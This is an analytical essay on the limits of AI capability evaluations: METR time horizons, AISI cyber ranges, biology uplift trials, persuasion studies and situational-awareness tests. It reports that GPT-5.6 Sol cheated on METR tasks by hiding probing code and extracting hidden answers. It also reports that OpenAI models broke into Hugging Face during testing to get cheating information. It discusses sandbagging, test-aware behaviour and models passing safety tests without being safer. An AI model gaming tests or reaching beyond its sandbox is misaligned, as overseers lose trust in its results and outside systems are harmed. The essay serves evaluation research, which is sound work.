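The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100%. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the flaws in CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, have descriptions too vague to work from, so it treats 95% as the maximum. It puts the maximum for ExploitGym at 65%, because the benchmark's creators think that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the full attack. A model that scored 60% on ExploitGym would be close to that maximum, but would look mediocre to anyone who assumed the maximum was 100%.

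Models soon reach top scores on the harder tests too. When Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws in training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built a private version of the test from 20 more recent flaws.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, publishes a measure that should be harder to saturate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI is usually several times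 faster than people on the tasks it completes.

METR pays skilled professionals to do many of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is again an S-shaped function. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

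METR needs many tasks on both sides of that point to locate it reliably, and it has few long ones. In January 2026, it expanded its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and none takes more than 30, according to METR's March 2026 analysis of its methods. When METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55. It now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

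The tasks are also limited mostly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals that a program can check. METR finds that models do worse on messier work. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, it reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. A horizon on software tasks, short or long, is therefore weak evidence about how long a model could keep up a deception.

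GPT-5.6 Sol caused a further problem by cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In June 2026, METR reported that Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in the same harness, and that the time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts:

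| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

An attempt that ends in cheating does not show whether the model could have done the task properly. If it could have, scoring the attempt as a failure underestimates the model's time horizon. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

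METR's usual method also gives no credit for the skill Sol did show. Breaking into a test environment to find the answers is a kind of hacking, but METR counted each case as a failure at software work, so Sol's score fell as the evidence of a dangerous skill grew. METR noticed the hacking because it read the attempts, but someone who saw only the figure of 11.3 hours would not know about it.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. It relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This is sensible when one test breaks down, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden gain, which would be a departure from it. METR notes that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the post, but says this did not change its conclusions.

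### The evaluation gap

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. They attribute it partly to benchmarks that don't measure the skill they claim to, such as multiple-choice tests that a model can answer by a shortcut. Good scores may also fail to predict what happens with real users. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. And testers can't foresee every way a system might fail. For example, some models that refused a harmful request complied when someone rephrased it in the past tense.

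Much of this evidence concerns models that do better in tests than in use. The opposite problem matters to a company trying to rule out a dangerous skill, since tests can also miss skills that a model has. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers often miss faults, particularly when they have little access to the system or few resources. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

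### Acting before a test gives a clear answer

A company has to choose its safeguards without being certain whether its model is dangerous. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would cost it $1 million, and that releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $50 million of harm. The safeguards are worth having whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2%. If the company initially put that probability at 20%, a low score on a test that detects 60% of dangerous models would lower it to about 9%, so the safeguards would still be worth having. A low score on a test that detects 95% of them would lower it to about 1%, and the company could reasonably do without the safeguards.

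Companies can allow for weak tests with a safety margin, which means acting at a score below the level thought to be dangerous. If a skill becomes dangerous at 80% on some test, a company might add safeguards at 60%, in case better elicitation would raise the score. It is hard to know how large the margin should be. A margin of 20 points would have been too small for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where changing the harness added 37 points to its best score.

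METR has left room for error less formally. Before testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had concluded that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to make them dangerous in either of the two ways it was checking, by automating AI research or by copying themselves and escaping control. METR then judged the new model low-risk as well. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, and even the upper end of the confidence interval was less than six hours.

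As a precaution, companies also sometimes treat a model as having reached a dangerous level because they can't show that it hasn't. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

OpenAI did something similar with Astra. Its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two thresholds for dangerous skills, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

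OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

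By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also taken full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI released the model two days later but at first limited access to its most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers.

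If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have gone more than three weeks without some of the protections it later decided were necessary. But Astra's strong results on tests of a skill that OpenAI was already tracking, and had already set a threshold for, prompted the August announcement. A company can't use the same rule for a skill that nobody has listed, because it could never rule out such a skill in any model and would have to designate every model or none.

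### When a low score is simply true

The main objection to this suspicion is that most weak results may be correct. The unfinished version of Mythos Preview used in some early comparisons was about level with GPT-5.5 at hacking, so anyone who assumed it was hiding its strength would have been wrong.

Changing the harness also often makes little difference. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran the same tasks on the old and new systems. The time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 56 to 59 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old software, but o3's horizon changed only from 94 to 78 minutes. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, criticises METR for not using the companies' own coding tools, then adds a correction that METR had tried Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's tool and found no significant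 difference. ARC-AGI-3 is probably unusually sensitive to the harness because its games depend so heavily on remembering what earlier moves revealed.

Treating every low score as concealment would also make testing useless. It assumes a detection rate of zero, so a low score would never change anyone's mind. Safe and dangerous models would get the same safeguards, and a company would have little reason to pay for tests that could never clear a model. Unneeded safeguards also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

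Doubts about a low score are much more useful when they point to a fault that someone can check. OpenAI became suspicious of GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score because the model did so well elsewhere, but AI skills are so uneven that this alone was weak evidence of a fault. Stronger evidence came from reading the attempts, finding that the harness erased the model's reasoning, and seeing the score nearly triple after two settings were changed. If several teams had looked for such faults, tried better harnesses and still got about 13%, the best explanation would have been that Sol was bad at the games.

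## Whether dangerous reasoning can be measured directly

The company in the opening example had no score for long-range planning or for working out what its testers believed. If companies can and do test for such skills directly, premise 4 no longer holds.

A test can target a harmful outcome, such as the theft of data from a corporate network, or a skill in a hazardous field, such as growing a virus or changing someone's mind. It can also target the general reasoning behind both, which includes planning over weeks, modelling other people's beliefs and understanding one's own situation. The company in the example needed a test of general reasoning, but the best current tests measure outcomes and skills in specific fields.

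### Starting from the harm

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that AI developers design tests to cover as many plausible threat models as they can. A threat model is an account of who might cause a particular harm and how. Kokotajlo and Christiano, who had disagreed about economic growth as a metric, both contributed to the paper. It lists nine dangerous capabilities. Some belong to hazardous fields, such as hacking and acquiring weapons. Others are general reasoning, such as long-range planning and situational awareness, which is an AI model's understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. The list omits generally useful skills such as understanding text, although Shevlane and colleagues accept that these could also contribute to harm.

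CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains how to turn a threat model into a test. The tester has to name:

1. the harm, and the point at which it counts as having happened;
2. the actor, and the skills, money and equipment that this actor already has;
3. the bottleneck, meaning the obstacle that AI might remove or weaken;
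4. the change that the AI system makes, compared with the tools the actor had before.

CSIS compares a harm to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder that may be too short to reach it. AI can add to those resources, but how much it helps depends on the actor. In August 2026, for example, researchers used AI models of genomes to design thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria. They made nearly 300, and 16 worked. The researchers were experts with specially trained models and a laboratory, and a novice with the same models would still have lacked most of what the work required.

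How much added harm a test detects depends on which actors the tester chooses. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% for each of 1,000 novices, and from 20% to 50% for each of ten expert groups. That adds four expected successes among the novices and three among the expert groups, so a test on experts alone would miss more than half of the added harm.

Two of the tests described below fit the scheme roughly as follows:

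| | Network test | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Stealing data from a company's protected database | Making a virus from its genetic sequence |
| Actor | Someone with access to the network but little skill | A novice with a well-equipped laboratory |
| Bottleneck | Many hours of expert hacking | Practical laboratory skill |
| Change | How much of the attack the model completes alone | How many more novices succeed with a model's help |

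### Attacking a network from start to finish

AISI has built simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can record partial progress.

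Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Those figures imply that its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged only about 18 steps, little further than Opus 4.6. The three attempts it finished account for most of the difference between the two models' averages.

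A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, this improvement could be luck, since two equally good versions with nine successes between them would split them 6 to 3 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before.

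AISI acknowledged that these networks were easy targets, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results on a harder target, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and in which AISI did not plant a way in. AISI told the models to take control of the research department's computers and left them to work out how. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

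The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing these results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can do on this network, since a larger budget or better software might improve their performance, but it would be wrong to treat the results as a minimum success rate against real companies. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' defences for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which an ordinary attacker would have to get around.

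According to CSIS, in July 2026 OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. One case can't show how often such attacks would work, but it does show that models can succeed against real networks as well as those built for testing.

### Helping novices in a laboratory

Some harms require physical work by a person, so a test of the outcome has to include people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 76 of them internet access without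 language models, and gave the other 77 internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off.

The main measure was whether someone finished all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories often use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with language models finished all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

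So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if the models had doubled the success rate and ten people had finished, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models seriously hindering people or helping them considerably.

The models look more useful on smaller measures of progress. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that language models make success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They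 chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, which means it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA fragments and materials when people were choosing what to order. Between the second week and the eighth, participants using language models came to see the models as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

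A written test would have given a very different impression. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for producing a virus as people using only the internet. If 20% of the internet users had succeeded, about 54% of the model users would have. But writing a plan is only one part of the work, and Hong's trial suggests that it was not the main obstacle for novices in 2025. The trial can't show whether the models of late 2026 would help more.

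### Changing people's minds

Persuasive skill could contribute to many harms, from fraud to talking auditors into approving a dangerous model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 18,978 conversations. In most experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

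To give the humans a fair chance, the researchers included 56 elite debaters among the persuaders, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the control chat, the debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further and AI moved them about 13 points further. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

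In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, so the original advantage doesn't show that AI understands people better than champion debaters do. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds.

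The AI's lead in persuasion therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can provide in a few minutes. The slower version still performed as well as the best human group, but the experiment can't show whether it did so by modelling what each person believed. A high persuasion score is good evidence of skill in a hazardous field, but much weaker evidence of the general reasoning in premise 3.

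Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's ratings had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This wouldn't matter to a fraudster who needs one payment, but someone trying to change a country's politics would have to keep the conversations going.

Other tests come closer to manipulation. Shevlane and colleagues describe one that Google DeepMind has used, a game called Make-me-say where the model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Success probably depends more on predicting the other person and less on supplying facts.

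### Testing the reasoning itself

Some researchers have tried to test general reasoning without tying it to a harm. The best-known attempt, the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024), has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Models have to report facts about themselves, recognise their own text, identify what kind of setting they are running in, and follow instructions that depend on such knowledge.

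Laine and colleagues found that general knowledge only partly predicts a model's score, which supports premise 5. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model reasons well about itself, because a developer can train it to give its own name and training cutoff date, which lets it answer some of the questions from memory.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) reduces this problem by having models predict aspects of their own behaviour. A model can't run a copy of itself to find the answer, so it has to estimate how it would respond. Testers can check the prediction by running the model, and the answer is unlikely to be in any training text because it differs from one model to another.

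Phuong and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, built early tests of self-reasoning, in which a model has to think about itself or its own setup in order to finish a task. *MISR* (2024) breaks tasks of this kind into parts. In the base version, the model does only the ordinary work. In the explicit version, the instructions tell it to make the necessary change to itself. In the full version, the model has to realise for itself that it needs to make the change. If the parts are independent, the chance of success on the full version is:

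P(full) = P(work) × P(change when told) × P(realising it is needed)

The leading models of 2024 usually managed the ordinary work and made the change about half the time when told to, but did badly on the full version. If, to use invented figures, a model succeeded at the ordinary work 90% of the time, made the change when told to 50% of the time, and succeeded at the full version 9% of the time, its chance of realising that the change was needed would be 0.09 / (0.9 × 0.5), or 20%. This calculation comes closer than most tests to isolating a single piece of reasoning, because it removes failures with other causes.

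It is still unclear what the remaining 20% measures. The model may have been unable to work out that it needed to change itself, which would be a lack of capability. Or it may have been able to but does not usually consider the possibility, which would be closer to propensity. A prompt such as "consider whether your own settings are the problem" might help testers tell the two apart, but it would give away part of the answer.

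*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on the model of that name, uses results of this kind to conclude that the risk of severe harm from deceptive behaviour was low because the model had limited situational awareness. Outside testers also judged that the model was not good enough at covertly pursuing its own goals to cause a catastrophe. These judgments apply only to the model tested, so a company that relies on its models lacking a skill has to test for that skill again in every new model. These results are from well before Astra.

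Planning is harder to isolate, and the best evidence comes from the network attacks. Shevlane and colleagues define long-horizon planning as making plans with many dependent steps, in many fields, and adapting them to unexpected obstacles. They add that the skill should carry over to new settings without much trial and error. The Last Ones tests the dependent steps. Zero Energy also tests adaptation, because the models had to find their own route, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools. But both tests concern hacking, so they don't show how well the models would plan a business or a deception. GPT-6.2 Astra also used a median of 73 million tokens per run, enough for a lot of trial and error.

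### Reasoning that serves good and bad ends

Someone who can plan a long attack can probably also plan a long research project. If both take the same reasoning, a test of that reasoning measures ability, not danger, and there may be no way to measure danger separately.

The tests above give this objection plenty of support. The AI that out-persuaded professional fundraisers was raising money for children. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which AI persuaded people mainly by giving them relevant facts, as honest campaigners also do. On hacking, CSIS notes that systems in a US government competition found 18 unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 repairs. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

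The best reply is that danger depends on the whole situation, not on the skill alone. In CSIS's account, a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. Testers can measure that without deciding whether planning is good or bad in itself. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it has harmful goals. OpenAI similarly defines its Critical level by attacks that a model could complete. A model that can complete them is dangerous in the wrong hands even if most of its users are defenders.

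For persuasion, testers can isolate part of the harm by checking facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and that people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Two models with the same persuasion score could therefore mislead people to very different degrees, and a fact-checker could measure the difference. But this would mostly reflect the models' propensity to mislead, and a dishonest user could tell the more truthful model to lie.

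The reply is much weaker for general reasoning, because planning and modelling beliefs contribute to almost every serious harm and to almost all useful work. A tester would have to call either every leading model dangerous or none of them, depending on how strict the tester was. The objection therefore holds against a danger score for reasoning by itself, but it only slightly weakens the case for testing for a specified outcome.

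### When the parts do not predict the whole

Testing the skills that an attack or laboratory procedure requires is less expensive than running a full trial, but scores on those separate skills may be a poor guide to performance on the whole task, as the argument about weak stages would suggest.

AISI's own tests support this. Besides the ranges, AISI has narrower tasks that each require finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under a tight limit on computing. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time under the limit, and the sixth every time without it. On The Last Ones, however, the newer Mythos Preview finished in only 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

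The contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is sharper. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, gives average success rates on single tasks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
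| AISI's Zero Energy network | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

Someone who saw only the first three rows would probably have called Astra a modest improvement. Compounding over a long attack and saturation of the single tasks could both help explain the jump in the last row. The gap between the models might be smaller on a network with alert defenders, because the two were about equally good at avoiding detection. That skill mattered less on Zero Energy, where no security staff were watching. Irregular did not see Astra succeed against any fully hardened target, which is another reason to be cautious about generalizing from Zero Energy.

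In biology, component scores made a small or uncertain change in performance on the whole task look large, whereas in hacking they made a large change look small. Models were beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge by 2025, but Hong and colleagues found that they had no significant effect on whether novices could finish the laboratory work. Because the error can go in either direction, a tester can't get a safe estimate by adding a fixed allowance to component scores.

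Testers can measure the whole act and record how far each attempt gets. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps showed that models were getting halfway through The Last Ones before any model had finished it. Hong and colleagues' 22 steps showed possible benefits that the completion rate didn't. Measuring progress is harder on a network like Zero Energy, where AISI built in no attack route and can't know in advance which steps an attack will take. Testers can still read the records of failed runs, but then the score depends on their judgment.

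### Tests that become training material

Publishing a test gives developers something to train on. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a company could train a model to pass a safety test without making the model any safer. This might be deliberate, as with Volkswagen and emissions tests, or accidental, if the questions ended up in the training data. Even a company that never trains on the test may end up selecting training methods that produce models that only appear safe, if it keeps discarding models that fail.

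A test of dangerous skills creates a further risk, because someone could use its tasks to teach a model those skills. Beren's suspicion about Mythos Preview is a version of this. Shevlane and colleagues also worry that publishing the results may encourage others to attempt an attack by proving it is possible.

Keeping tests private prevents much of this. Zero Energy was new when AISI first used it, so the Astra models probably didn't succeed by remembering the answers. Training also can't easily produce a false success in a test of outcomes. A model that has practised on hundreds of simulated networks and then breaks into an unfamiliar one has the skill, whatever its developer intended. Training is more likely to make low scores misleading, since a developer can teach a model to refuse or fail familiar tasks without removing the skill behind them.

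Tests of situational awareness are especially vulnerable because reading about AI tests can help models understand them. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* describes an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023) in which models could pass a test after further training on a description of it, without seeing any examples. Publishing questions about how AI is tested could therefore increase the awareness those questions measure. Keeping the questions private avoids this, but outsiders then can't check their quality.

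Private tests also take a long time to replace. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, if developers start building a test twice as long as models can complete, models may be able to solve it by the time it is ready.

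### What testers can measure now

Testers can now measure some harmful outcomes directly, chiefly in hacking, where a model can carry out a whole attack inside a computer. If a model succeeds on a cyber range, a simulated network used for testing, that is strong evidence that it can do at least that much. The main uncertainty is how well the result applies to networks that people are defending, which AISI could reduce by adding defenders to the range.

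Researchers can also measure skills in hazardous fields, but the results are harder to interpret. Persuasion experiments give precise figures for short conversations with strangers. Laboratory trials come much closer to the real harm, but they are slow and need many participants. If about 7% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Companies would probably have released better models by the time such a trial ended.

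Nobody yet has a comparably good measure of general reasoning. There are tests for situational awareness and self-reasoning, but these cover small parts of the skill, and a model's answers may reflect memory or habit as much as reasoning. Testers mostly have to infer planning skill from success in a particular field.

The company in the opening example would therefore be only partly better off today. If it ran its model on a network like Zero Energy, the model's unusual skill at planning would probably show up as unusual skill at hacking. A range would be much less likely to reveal that the model was also good at working out what its testers believed, because the attack doesn't require that skill.

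## How to look for skills nobody has listed

If the company in the opening example had suspected that its model could work out what its testers believed, it could have tested for that. A skill that nobody had thought of is harder to test for, and few benchmarks try to. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorts safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. Only two tested for behaviour that nobody had foreseen, compared with 33 for risks that people expected but did not yet understand.

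Even skills on official lists can lack tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) matched benchmark questions to thirteen capabilities named in EU rules on AI and found none for three of them, including self-replication and AI research. Handling several kinds of input, such as text and images, accounted for 81.3% of the capability questions. These gaps are in common benchmarks, and specialist testers fill some of them. METR, for example, has assessed models for both self-replication and AI research.

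### Rating tasks by what they demand

One way to go beyond a list of tests is to predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't been given. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

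GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated with the consensus of five people at 0.86 on average. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. The chance of success roughly follows the S-shaped curve used in Epoch AI's index, σ(s × (ability − demand)), where s is again the steepness and the task's demand replaces a benchmark's difficulty.

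As an invented example, a company wants to know whether a model could read a long email thread and work out which of four managers still believes that a product will ship on time. Nobody has tested this, but a rater can estimate what it demands:

| Scale | Demand of the task | Ability of model A | Ability of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling other minds | 4 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
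| Everyday knowledge | 1 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Model A has the slightly higher average, but the task depends mostly on modelling other minds. If s is 2, that curve gives model A about a 12% chance of success and model B about 77%, so going by the average score would have meant choosing the model less likely to succeed.

For real forecasts, Zhou and colleagues train a small statistical program on each model's results. It takes the 18 ratings, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance of success. They judge it by AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They compared it with two programs that worked from the text of the question, one a fine-tuned language model and the other based on the average meaning of the words:

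| What the program had to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Average word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings are most useful on the least familiar material, which is what someone looking for unlisted skills needs. But a score of 0.75 still leaves many wrong forecasts. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which does not mean that 88% of predictions are right.

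Forecasts for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, also got worse on new benchmarks. Their AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem partly to a shortage of very hard questions.

The profiles showed one gain that bears on premise 1. Models that reason at length before answering, including o1 and small models that learned from DeepSeek's R1, were much better than the rest at modelling other minds. Developers advertise such models mainly for mathematics and code. The researchers call the result surprising but advise caution, since only about 300 questions tested this ability.

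That shortage is a serious blind spot for premise 3, because most of the benchmarks made no demand on this scale. None of the 18 scales measures long-range planning, and all the questions were text. The ADeLe Team, which created the scales, acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version in March 2025.

The team makes a good argument for choosing scales in advance instead of extracting them from scores. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so a dangerous skill that only the newest model has would hardly affect the factors. A scale chosen in advance could show it, as long as somebody had thought to include that scale.

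### Letting models propose the tests

Demand ratings can predict success on a new task, but someone still has to think of the task. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, give this job to a language model, which they call the scientist. It tests another model, or a copy of itself, in a loop:

1. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, with instructions and a way to score the answers.
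2. It checks the proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty after seeing how easily the other model copes.
3. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to existing tasks.
4. The other model attempts the tasks several times. A program or GPT-4o grades the answers, and the system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that the scientist judged new and interesting, at about 10 cents each. The tasks ranged from code to legal questions. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

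Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic grades, though less so on tasks they rated very difficult, and the automatic grades were slightly too generous. One success that Lu and colleagues display looks doubtful. GPT-4o had to identify an object from three views, and the side view was a rectangle with a triangle on top. It answered "a square pyramid", which accounts for the triangle but not the rectangle.

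A dangerous new skill would probably show up on hard tasks, so grading them poorly is a serious problem. A scientist that can't tell a brilliant plan from a plausible one could propose the right test and then record the wrong result. Lu and colleagues answer that recognising a solution is often easier than producing one. This is true of a working exploit, but much less true of a month-long deception.

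After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the latest proposals still counted as new and interesting, so the search was far from complete. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 2,873 new tasks in 46 clusters when it tested GPT-4o, compared with 25 clusters when GPT-4o tested itself. Some of Claude's tasks were of kinds that GPT-4o had not proposed. A scientist that stops finding new tasks may only have run out of ideas. Using several different scientists would help, but models that learned from similar text may miss the same tasks. All the tasks in these experiments were short text exchanges, which can't reveal skill at work lasting days.

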